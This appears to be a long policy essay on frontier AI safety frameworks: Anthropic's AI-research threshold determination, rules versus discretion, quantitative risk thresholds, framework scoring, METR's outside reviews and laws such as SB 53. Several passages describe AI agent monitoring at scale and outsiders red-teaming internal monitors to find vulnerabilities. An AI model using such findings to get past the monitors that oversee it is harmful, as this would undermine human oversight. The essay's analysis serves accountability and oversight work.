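| Before METR's report | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress is about 1.7 times as fast |
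| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has happened before, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR published its assessment between the two amendments. Anthropic had already written that it might be about to meet the threshold, so the assessment did not necessarily force the determination. On the day METR's report came out, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of its conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say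 exactly how much.

In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic says that the model does not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. However, whether progress has doubled depends on the pace of the whole company over a year, which cannot be determined from any single model. Judging models against the threshold one at a time therefore made less sense once Anthropic had defined it as a rate of progress. In the second amendment, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

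A good argument for letting an expectation count is that an index can show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waited for the evidence would always act late. Anthropic acknowledged that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But according to Zinner, Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much faster they would make its research, or when.

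Some observers thought no forecast was necessary. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. If she is right, the determination was correct but late. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right, Anthropic's progress had not yet doubled when it made the determination, and whether the determination was correct depends entirely on a forecast Anthropic has not published.

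The choice of document also makes the determination harder to interpret. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 for its shares in the same amendment. Companies describe risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding something. That gave Anthropic a reason to declare the threshold met as soon as it seemed likely. Anthropic also had a reason not to frighten investors, though some may have seen faster research as good news. It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the decision.

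### What changed after the determination

The filing committed Anthropic to very little. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the speed of Anthropic's progress, its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published it, so the public knows the result of the determination but not most of the reasoning.

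Anthropic's policy describes what the company plans to do at this threshold. It wants to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records all critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour, by staff or the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of whether its models behave as intended. It aims to find more jailbreaks of its misuse safeguards internally than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined.

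Some of this work had begun before the determination. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system checked their actions before they took effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month, and the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These figures show that monitoring on this scale is possible, but not how much harmful activity the monitors missed, which will matter more as the agents do a larger share of the research.

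Rodriguez wants Anthropic to do what it said it would, including securing its models against the world's best-resourced hackers. Holding the company to this would be easier if its plans had deadlines that started at the determination. The policy's aims are demanding, but Anthropic can spend a long time working towards them while its models keep improving at the faster pace.

The most concrete new restraint is Amodei's 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its effect depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, about one every six weeks. If work on each model could begin only once the previous one was helping with research, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle from six weeks to eight and reduce a doubled pace of progress to 1.5 times the original. But researchers can keep working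 with older models during the wait, so it will probably slow Anthropic down by much less.

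## Fixed rules or discretion: the arguments

Anthropic wrote a number into its AI research threshold and still had to decide what the number meant. People who defend discretion see nothing wrong with that, since they want a company's staff to weigh all the evidence. People who want fixed rules object that a company that interprets its own threshold can put off declaring it crossed for as long as it likes. Both sides think the tests are poor, but they disagree about how far to trust a company that has to rely on them.

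### The case for discretion

Supporters of discretion argue that a test score is only a proxy for danger, that threats change faster than companies rewrite their tests, and that a cut-off fixed in advance can trigger at the wrong time or tempt developers to train their models for the test. They conclude that a fixed cut-off will often give the wrong answer, so people who can see the rest of the evidence should be free to overrule it.

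Both sides agree that scores are proxies, but removing the cut-off doesn't give decision-makers better evidence. They see the same scores, with more freedom in how to interpret them. Defenders of discretion can reply that people notice when a test has broken. OpenAI's staff distrusted Astra's perfect score on known browser vulnerabilities and wrote a harder test, which no cut-off would have required. This argument holds when a test has visibly failed. When the evidence is merely thin, people tend to fall back on what they already believed, and a fixed rule might do no worse.

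Some new dangers fall outside existing tests. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of models that can read very long documents. A company that tests only what a model learned in training will miss the help the model can give once a user supplies the missing knowledge. But a company can rewrite a rule quickly. Anthropic, for example, issued four amendments to its policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Even a rule that changes every month binds a company more than discretion does, because each change leaves a dated text to compare with the last one, whereas a change of mind inside a committee may leave nothing that outsiders can see.

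Fixed numbers have triggered at the wrong time. Anthropic's models passed the experts' average on its virology questions when the company still couldn't say whether they would help an attacker. Triggering early does little harm if it leads only to more testing, but it causes trouble when a crude number triggers a halt. A company could therefore keep the number and soften the consequence. But something must eventually trigger a halt, and a company that softens every consequence no longer has a rule.

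In a test of dangerous abilities, the company wants a low score. It could get one by testing with weak prompts, which would be cheating, or by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model, which would make the model safer. The worry about training for the test is more serious for tests of safeguards, where the company wants a high refusal rate and can train on the test questions. Keeping the questions secret would help, as would using a tester the company doesn't control. Discretion is open to similar abuse, since staff can choose which results to emphasise.

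### The case against discretion

Critics of discretion object that the executives who decide whether to release a model lose revenue, and perhaps their lead, if they hold it back. Terms such as "significant" help or "many" systems are loose enough to justify either decision, and close cases are common. A company in this position will probably release too much, even if each decision looks defensible.

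Executives also stand to lose a great deal from a catastrophe, which should make them careful. But the losses from a delayed launch are certain and immediate, while a catastrophe is unlikely in any one case and most of the harm would fall on other people. The same executives approve the rules, so a rule doesn't remove their interest in avoiding delays. But a company that sets a limit years ahead doesn't know which product it will delay, and if it wants to relax a published limit just before a launch, it has to do so in public.

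Numbers need interpretation just as vague terms do, as the two readings of doubled progress showed. Legal systems manage with vague words like "reasonable", but courts decide what those words mean and both parties have to accept the decision. An AI company decides what the words in its own policy mean, and can interpret them differently next time.

The claim that close cases tend to be decided in favour of release needs more support. Companies have sometimes chosen caution instead. Anthropic switched on stricter biology protections without proof that it needed them, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical on evidence that would have supported only a High rating if "many" were read strictly. Caution caused fairly little disruption in both cases, since Anthropic's measures affected few users and OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. A finding that Anthropic's model had crossed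 the threshold for novel biological weapons would have been more awkward, and the company judged the model to be below it. Outside reviewers agreed with the result for a later model, so this judgement is hardly proof of bias.

Drift can also come from comparing each model with the one before. Google and OpenAI have both placed a model below a threshold partly because it differed little from its predecessor. If each new model were 5% more capable than the last, and a company treated that difference as too small to matter, then after ten models its system would be 63% more capable than the last one it examined in full.

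The wording of the frameworks has shifted too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares successive versions from two companies. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example of substantially faster AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". xAI promised in a February 2025 draft to notify law enforcement immediately, but by August wrote that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal process. But neither company published its reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more discretion.

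### October 2024: Anthropic drops its fixed tests

When Anthropic first rewrote its scaling policy, it replaced tests named in advance with a written argument that a model was safe enough. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described this as a "more flexible and nuanced approach". Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

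Critics thought the policy had become more subjective. The first version, with its 50% trigger, had many loopholes, including one that let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test had been too conservative, but it was at least meant to set a condition that test results could settle. The new condition was the opinion of two executives. One critic also asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility instead of less after a year of experience.

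Another reader pointed out that the first policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and argued that executives could reject a staff finding that a model was safe but couldn't clear a model that staff thought dangerous. The critic conceded both points but still thought the policy had got worse. The limit on executives is less reassuring than it seems, because the staff who write the report work for the executives who receive it.

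The new version was stricter in one respect, because it put the burden of proof on whoever thought a model was safe. That led to the precaution on biology in May 2025. But Anthropic relied on a staff survey to clear Claude Opus 4.6 under the same rules, so the record of the first rewrite doesn't clearly support either side.

### February 2026: the end of the pledge to pause

Sixteen months later, Anthropic gave up the commitment itself. In version 3.0, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. On its own, it would keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It would also describe a model's abilities and how Anthropic was monitoring for problems if the model gained serious opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic now listed security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers as a recommendation for the industry.

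Williams and Freund point out that before this change, Anthropic started from strong protections, which it might lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any protection already in place.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of such policies and led the work on version 3.0, defends the change from experience at Anthropic. In his view, the old policy worked when its target was ambitious but achievable. To protect Claude against jailbreaks on weapons questions, the company needed help from many teams with other priorities, and it got that help because everyone knew the leadership had publicly declared the goal. At the next level, Karnofsky saw no way to keep out state-backed hackers in the time available except by pausing development, perhaps for years,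 or doing something with a similar effect. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't take effect.

Karnofsky also says that the old policy put enormous pressure on Anthropic to find that its models were below the higher thresholds. If the company found a model over one of them, it might have to stop work, at great cost and with little visible benefit to the public. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure, and he expects people to write more honestly about risk in a report that doesn't trigger any action.

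This is probably the best argument against attaching severe consequences to a threshold, but it also supports the other side. If people at a company that takes these risks seriously felt pressure to reach a convenient finding, then commercial interest affects the people making the judgements. Anthropic's conduct since then fits both accounts. In November it declared its AI research threshold met, when doing so had few automatic consequences. In August, also with little at stake under the policy, it had publicly given an estimate of "less than a factor of 2" when its private estimate was just below two.

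Another reason Karnofsky opposes a binding promise to pause unilaterally is that a company can lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous, as Anthropic found with biology. If it stopped at that point, he thinks, it would look alarmist and its competitors would gain. He can imagine situations in which a pause would be right, but he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance. But without a definition set in advance, executives would have to recognise such a situation when they had the most to lose by stopping.

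Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind; kept the promise but used its exception for competitors' behaviour, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot; or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option, but worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They add that if Anthropic believes no company can hold back alone without falling behind, it should push harder for regulation.

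In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old promise. He still thinks the company broke a promise people had relied on, and that this will make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic of the company, who called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should answer for having made the promise.

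The second complaint is about the new text. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He thinks a company can always convince itself that its argument is good if enough depends on it, and he wouldn't trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments either. He accepts that a government with a veto over releases might abuse it. Until someone finds a judge that people can trust, he wants requirements concrete enough that a company could fail to meet them.

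How much Anthropic gave up depends on whether it would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought that unlikely. But Karnofsky believes that the old policy worked mainly because missing a public goal would have been embarrassing, and breaking a promise can be embarrassing even if everyone doubted it. He expects missed goals in the new Roadmap to embarrass the company similarly, but leaves open whether the effect will be as strong.

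### When a competitor releases first

Anthropic's promise to hold back always had an exception, which later became broader. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version of the policy, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, the exception applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

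OpenAI and Google allow themselves to consider competitors' models too. Meta built the comparison into its threshold. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, a model met the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a dangerous model might not meet it if a similar one already existed.

One reason for such clauses, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could put a company at a commercial disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

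But several companies can use the same excuse at once, even before any has released anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first release of a dangerous model adds 10 points to some measure of risk and a second, similar release adds 2. If two companies each expect the other to release soon, each may count its own contribution as 2 points and go ahead. The total then rises by 12 points, though neither company has broken its policy. An exception that applies when a competitor is only "about to" cross a threshold makes this mistake more likely. OpenAI's exception is easier to defend because the company must first confirm what its rival has done.

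In version 3.0, Anthropic added a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both approve the Risk Report if the company decides to go ahead largely because its model adds little to the existing risk. It also promised to make a considerable effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and the cost is comparable. According to thezvi, however, Anthropic didn't say what it would do in the most likely situation, where a close competitor has weaker protections.

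### Pairing measures of risk with measures of control

Some researchers think that companies need not choose between crude cut-offs and free judgement, because other industries have better rules. Campos and colleagues borrow theirs from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then works out how dangerous a model and how good its safeguards would have to be for the risk to reach that level, which produces pairs of numbers. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for instance through performance on a set of tasks, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator passes a given value, the control indicator must reach a matching value.

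Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people a year try to use a model for an attack, and that a model above a certain score would give each of them a 1% chance of success. Without safeguards, the company should expect two successful attacks a year. If it tolerates one every ten years, its safeguards have to stop 95% of the attempts, leaving ten a year. If a later model raises the chance of success to 2%, the safeguards have to stop 97.5%.

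Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and control) determine the third. Campos and colleagues note that developers often have few good safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can adjust only how capable they make the model. A company that can't get its safeguards beyond 95% would have to stop development until it could. Staff can do most of the calculation before the training run begins, which avoids an argument just before a release.

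This answers several complaints about simple cut-offs. The company has to explain why it set the number where it did, and it can go further if its safeguards improve. The company would also have to say what a refusal rate such as Astra's 91.5% was good enough for.

The weak point is the link between a test score and an attack. Staff can measure how many known attacks a safeguard stops, but the 200 attempts and the 1% chance of success are guesses. If the true chance of success were 5%, safeguards that stop 95% of attempts would allow a successful attack every two years instead of every ten. Campos and colleagues suggest using a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. They might estimate what hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became ten percentage points more likely to get malware into one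 of the largest American companies. This should produce more careful guesses, but experts can't practise predicting catastrophes the way weather forecasters practise predicting rain, by finding out the next day whether they were right.

### Explicit limits on the probability of harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

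A company could use such a limit directly, by estimating a model's risk before release and adding safeguards until the estimate is within the limit. Or it could use the limit to set its capability threshold, placing it at the point where the risk would become too high. Its staff would then test for the capability as they do now, but the threshold would have a stated purpose.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in a fixed limit on risk. Executives who have set the limit beforehand can't talk themselves into a higher one when a launch is near. Measuring risks on a common scale also shows where more spending on safety would do the most good, and the company stays free to choose its safeguards. But a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of safeguards should count,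 and what to do about uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make those choices.

The approach struggles most with rare harms. A company can't rely on its safety record, because it would take about 300 years without an attack to show, at 95% confidence, that the yearly risk was below 1%, and only if nothing changed during that time. So analysts break an attack into steps and multiply the probabilities. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a best guess of 20% and a plausible range of 10% to 40%. The best guess for the whole attack is 0.16%, but the result could be anywhere from 0.01%, if every step is at the low end, to 2.56%, if every step is at the high end. A limit of 1% falls inside that range. Errors in different steps may partly cancel out, but they may not if the same experts have misjudged the same model throughout.

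Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, until estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform decisions, including the choice of capability thresholds, but not settle them. That seems right, and it is more modest than the proposal by Campos and colleagues, who want development to stop when the controls fall short. Koessler and colleagues' recommendation also leaves the final judgement with people who have an interest in the answer. Even so, executives who accept a written estimate of 0.16% have shown which four numbers they believed, and a critic can dispute each of them, which isn't possible when executives only call a risk "acceptable".

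### How the published frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues measured how far companies were from this kind of risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the process, and these four parts count equally. Individual researchers gave the first scores, and two more checked them for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

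Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The table shows the results for the companies most relevant here and for G42, an Emirati company that came third. The last row combines the best score by any company on each criterion.

| | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
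| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, says how many deaths make a harm severe, but not what chance of such a harm it would accept. Meta scored well for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, but lost most of that score because it attached no probabilities to them and didn't explain how it had chosen its limits.

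Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of the frameworks, so these scores don't show that the companies are careless. A company with good habits scores badly if its document is short, and one that ignores its own promises can score well. The criteria came from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers. Someone who thinks that probabilities of catastrophe are mostly made up won't mind that companies decline to publish any. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework.

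Their scoring also required judgement. They found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, but a month earlier the Future of Life Institute had credited xAI with two numerical limits. Both readings are possible because xAI hedged so heavily.

In the last row of the table, which is the most relevant to the argument about rules, a company that copied its peers' best practice would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risk. Most companies could therefore do much better on governance with existing methods. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for analysing risk well may not exist yet, which is what one would expect if the probabilities are as hard to estimate as they seem.

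### Starting with principles and adding rules

If good rules don't exist yet, it may make sense to start with principles and write rules later, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend to governments in *From Principles to Rules*. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to developers what is required, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit cases where nobody yet knows the best practice, but they create more uncertainty and cost more to enforce.

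Under their proposal, governments would first require developers to follow broad principles, and would set rules only where a practice is well understood. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently hire people able to do this monitoring. As knowledge improved, governments would turn more of the principles into rules.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions this depends on. Two that favour discretion are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. But they also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, which is why they want close supervision from the start. And they assume that regulators, who lack expertise and information, can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They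 say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the beginning.

This approach handles rare harms better than a strict limit does, because a regulator can examine a company's reasons without agreeing on a probability. The later step of writing rules is harder, because people learn which rules work by seeing what goes wrong, and catastrophes are too rare for people to learn much from them. Rules for frequent, visible failures such as jailbreaks and stolen passwords will probably come first, and rules for the most harmful failures will probably come last.

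Anthropic has so far moved in the opposite direction, from a numerical trigger to strong arguments and public goals. That would be a reasonable starting point under Schuett and colleagues' proposal, provided that outsiders monitored the company closely.

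## What outsiders can verify and what the law requires

People outside an AI company see only what it publishes or agrees to show a reviewer. To check a determination, they need to know how the company worded the threshold, what the model scored, which score would have changed the result, how staff reasoned from the evidence, and whether anyone disagreed. Companies publish the wording and many of the scores, but much less of the rest.

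### What a reader can check

The table gives two cases for each item, one where readers had something to check and one where they didn't.

| What a reader needs | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress | A general OpenAI standard for safeguards on Critical models |
| Score | Astra's results on cyber tests | The expert exercise that set off Google's weapons alert for Gemini 3.7 Flash |
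| Cut-off | OpenAI's 31% on a set of virology questions | Google's alert thresholds |
| Reasoning | Why Google placed Gemini 3.7 Flash below the critical level for weapons | Why Google placed it below the critical level for cybersecurity |
| Dissent | Disagreement within METR's own team over Anthropic's pace | What OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended on Astra |

The wording of a policy is the easiest part for outsiders to follow. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, and for several of them it also links a redline, a copy with the changes marked. Readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, and Anthropic reworded both within six weeks. Anthropic lists no redline for version 3.0, although that version changed more than any other. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but without one, readers had to compare the two documents themselves or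 accept Anthropic's summary.

Outsiders can find the fullest reasoning in Anthropic's Risk Reports. The second, from August 2026, covers February to July and is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, two of the four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". These were the ratings for misalignment in high-stakes settings and for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In the weapons category, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months.

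No reader of the earlier report could have found that gap. If it already existed in February, even someone who checked every published argument would have reached too favourable a rating, because Anthropic's own staff didn't know about the gap either.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits that he was sceptical of these reports at first and has changed his mind, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. His opinion depends on the assumption that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. That seems a fair assumption, since a company that only wanted to look good would hardly have volunteered the classifier gap. But readers have no way to test it.

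Public goals can be hard to check too. In April, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to write a comprehensive internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Since that report is internal, outsiders can't judge whether it is comprehensive. Karnofsky counts on the embarrassment of missing a goal to motivate Anthropic, but this works only if people can tell when the company has missed one.

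### Who reviews a Risk Report

Anthropic selects the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Since version 3.2 of the policy (29 April 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice, and it can request a review itself. The Trust had not yet requested one when thezvi wrote about the August report, but Anthropic had been inviting METR to review its risk assessments since 2025.

METR reviews only parts of a Risk Report. Its list of publications includes reviews of the February report's section on automated research and the August report's sections on automated research and misalignment. The list includes no review of the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where the classifier gap was.

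METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It can therefore afford to displease an AI company, but it still needs access, and a company that disliked a review could decline to invite it back.

Outside review would matter less if companies had strong independent checks of their own, but most don't describe any. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks they examined a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that measure because of its Responsible Scaling Officer.

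### How METR's reviews developed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example of how outside review can work when a company keeps some information secret. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR publicly judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked, which gave readers an outside assessment of redactions they couldn't check themselves.

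In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again saw evidence that Anthropic hadn't published (METR, 2026). It also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from tests that it hadn't released. A reviewer's own evidence is especially useful because the company under review didn't select it.

The May review went less smoothly. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the published argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence that it kept private, and METR did not examine whether keeping it private was appropriate. METR then published an updated version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinions. A reviewer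 with no power to block anything can be expected to do little more than prompt improvements, and METR's criticism apparently did lead to a better report.

METR has also tried to depend less on any one company's invitation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could redact information but couldn't veto publication. They could also withdraw without the public being told. That term may have made it easier for them to join, but it limits what readers can infer from the list of participants, since a company could have dropped out because it disliked where the assessment was heading.

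Outsiders can check a company's claims by testing its systems as well as by reading its documents. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found new vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI. A safety case that relies on monitoring is much easier to believe after a capable outsider has tried to get past the monitor.

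### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in its most detailed look inside a company. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

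METR received more from Anthropic than it had expected, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't request or receive access to the unreleased models. It had Anthropic's scores for them and could ask researchers what the scores meant, but it couldn't rerun a test with different prompts, as it might have with direct access.

METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. The agreement let Anthropic remove any information that wasn't already public. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had removed something, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Describing what was missing was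 sometimes difficult, because a clear description would have revealed the redacted information.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, gave a longer explanation, which ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

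The safety argument for redaction is serious. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up is a bad idea. But the same argument applies to nearly all the evidence that would matter. The best proof that AI is speeding up research will usually be an account of how it does so, and the larger the speed-up, the more valuable that account will be to a competitor. A company following this reasoning would therefore redact most heavily when its findings were most alarming. Companies also have a commercial reason to redact this evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction each reason accounts for.

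Some kinds of disclosure would carry less risk because they would not help a competitor much. METR could state how confident it was in each conclusion with and without the secret evidence. A second organisation could also read the full report and say whether it agreed, as METR did with the redactions in 2025.

More people with access would also mean more ways for secrets to leak. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an AI company could reasonably want strict conditions before sharing details of its training methods.

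Even with the redactions, readers learned things Anthropic had not told them. METR had read the private version of the August Risk Report and concluded that the public version, overall, understated how much acceleration was occurring. From this, readers learned that "less than a factor of 2" had meant just under two. Brinsa notes that they also learned METR's staff weren't unanimous about the pace. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

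The review also came late. The August report described the models that existed on 15 July, and METR published its review of the research section sixteen weeks later, on 5 November, when Anthropic had already finished training newer models. A review that late can correct the record and improve the next report, but it can't stop a company from acting on a bad judgement in the meantime.

### What the law adds

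California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover internal use of models as well as their release. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The law requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the developer choose them. The thresholds do not have to be numbers. New York's RAISE Act takes the same basic approach of building on frameworks that developers write.

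Whether a bad judgement breaks such a law depends largely on how the company worded its promise. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline. If SB 53 had been in force, that violation would have been easy to prove, although the delay did almost no harm. OpenAI's promise that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm matters far more, but a prosecutor would have to show that the company's judgement was inconsistent with any possible meaning of that phrase. That would be very difficult if the company had followed its procedure and recorded its reasons.

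A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by making its framework vaguer. xAI removed two numerical limits from its framework in the first half of 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. It may have had reasons other than legal risk, but the change left a regulator with less to enforce. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement at least addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that companies weaken commitments without explaining why.

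SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is complying with its framework. This ban could cover some judgements that the rest of the law does not, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A prosecutor would have a weak case for calling Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" misleading, for example, because the statement was literally true, even though it left out an important detail.

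Companies may redact what they publish under SB 53, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These terms resemble METR's agreement with Anthropic. The main practical difference is that California's attorney general can go to court, whereas METR can only publish its disagreement.

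Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risks can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. The code calls for measurable thresholds, so a company without any could fall short of it, however careful its judgements were. It is therefore the only one of these rules that addresses how a company defines danger as well as whether it keeps its promises.

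"Measurable" does not have to mean numerical, though. A panel of experts could measure whether a model replaces a specialist, for example, and their answer would still be a judgement. The Future of Life Institute judged the public thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI to be mostly qualitative, although both companies have signed the code. Either the companies have interpreted the requirement loosely, or they show the AI Office more than they publish, which would help regulators but not anyone else who wanted to check.

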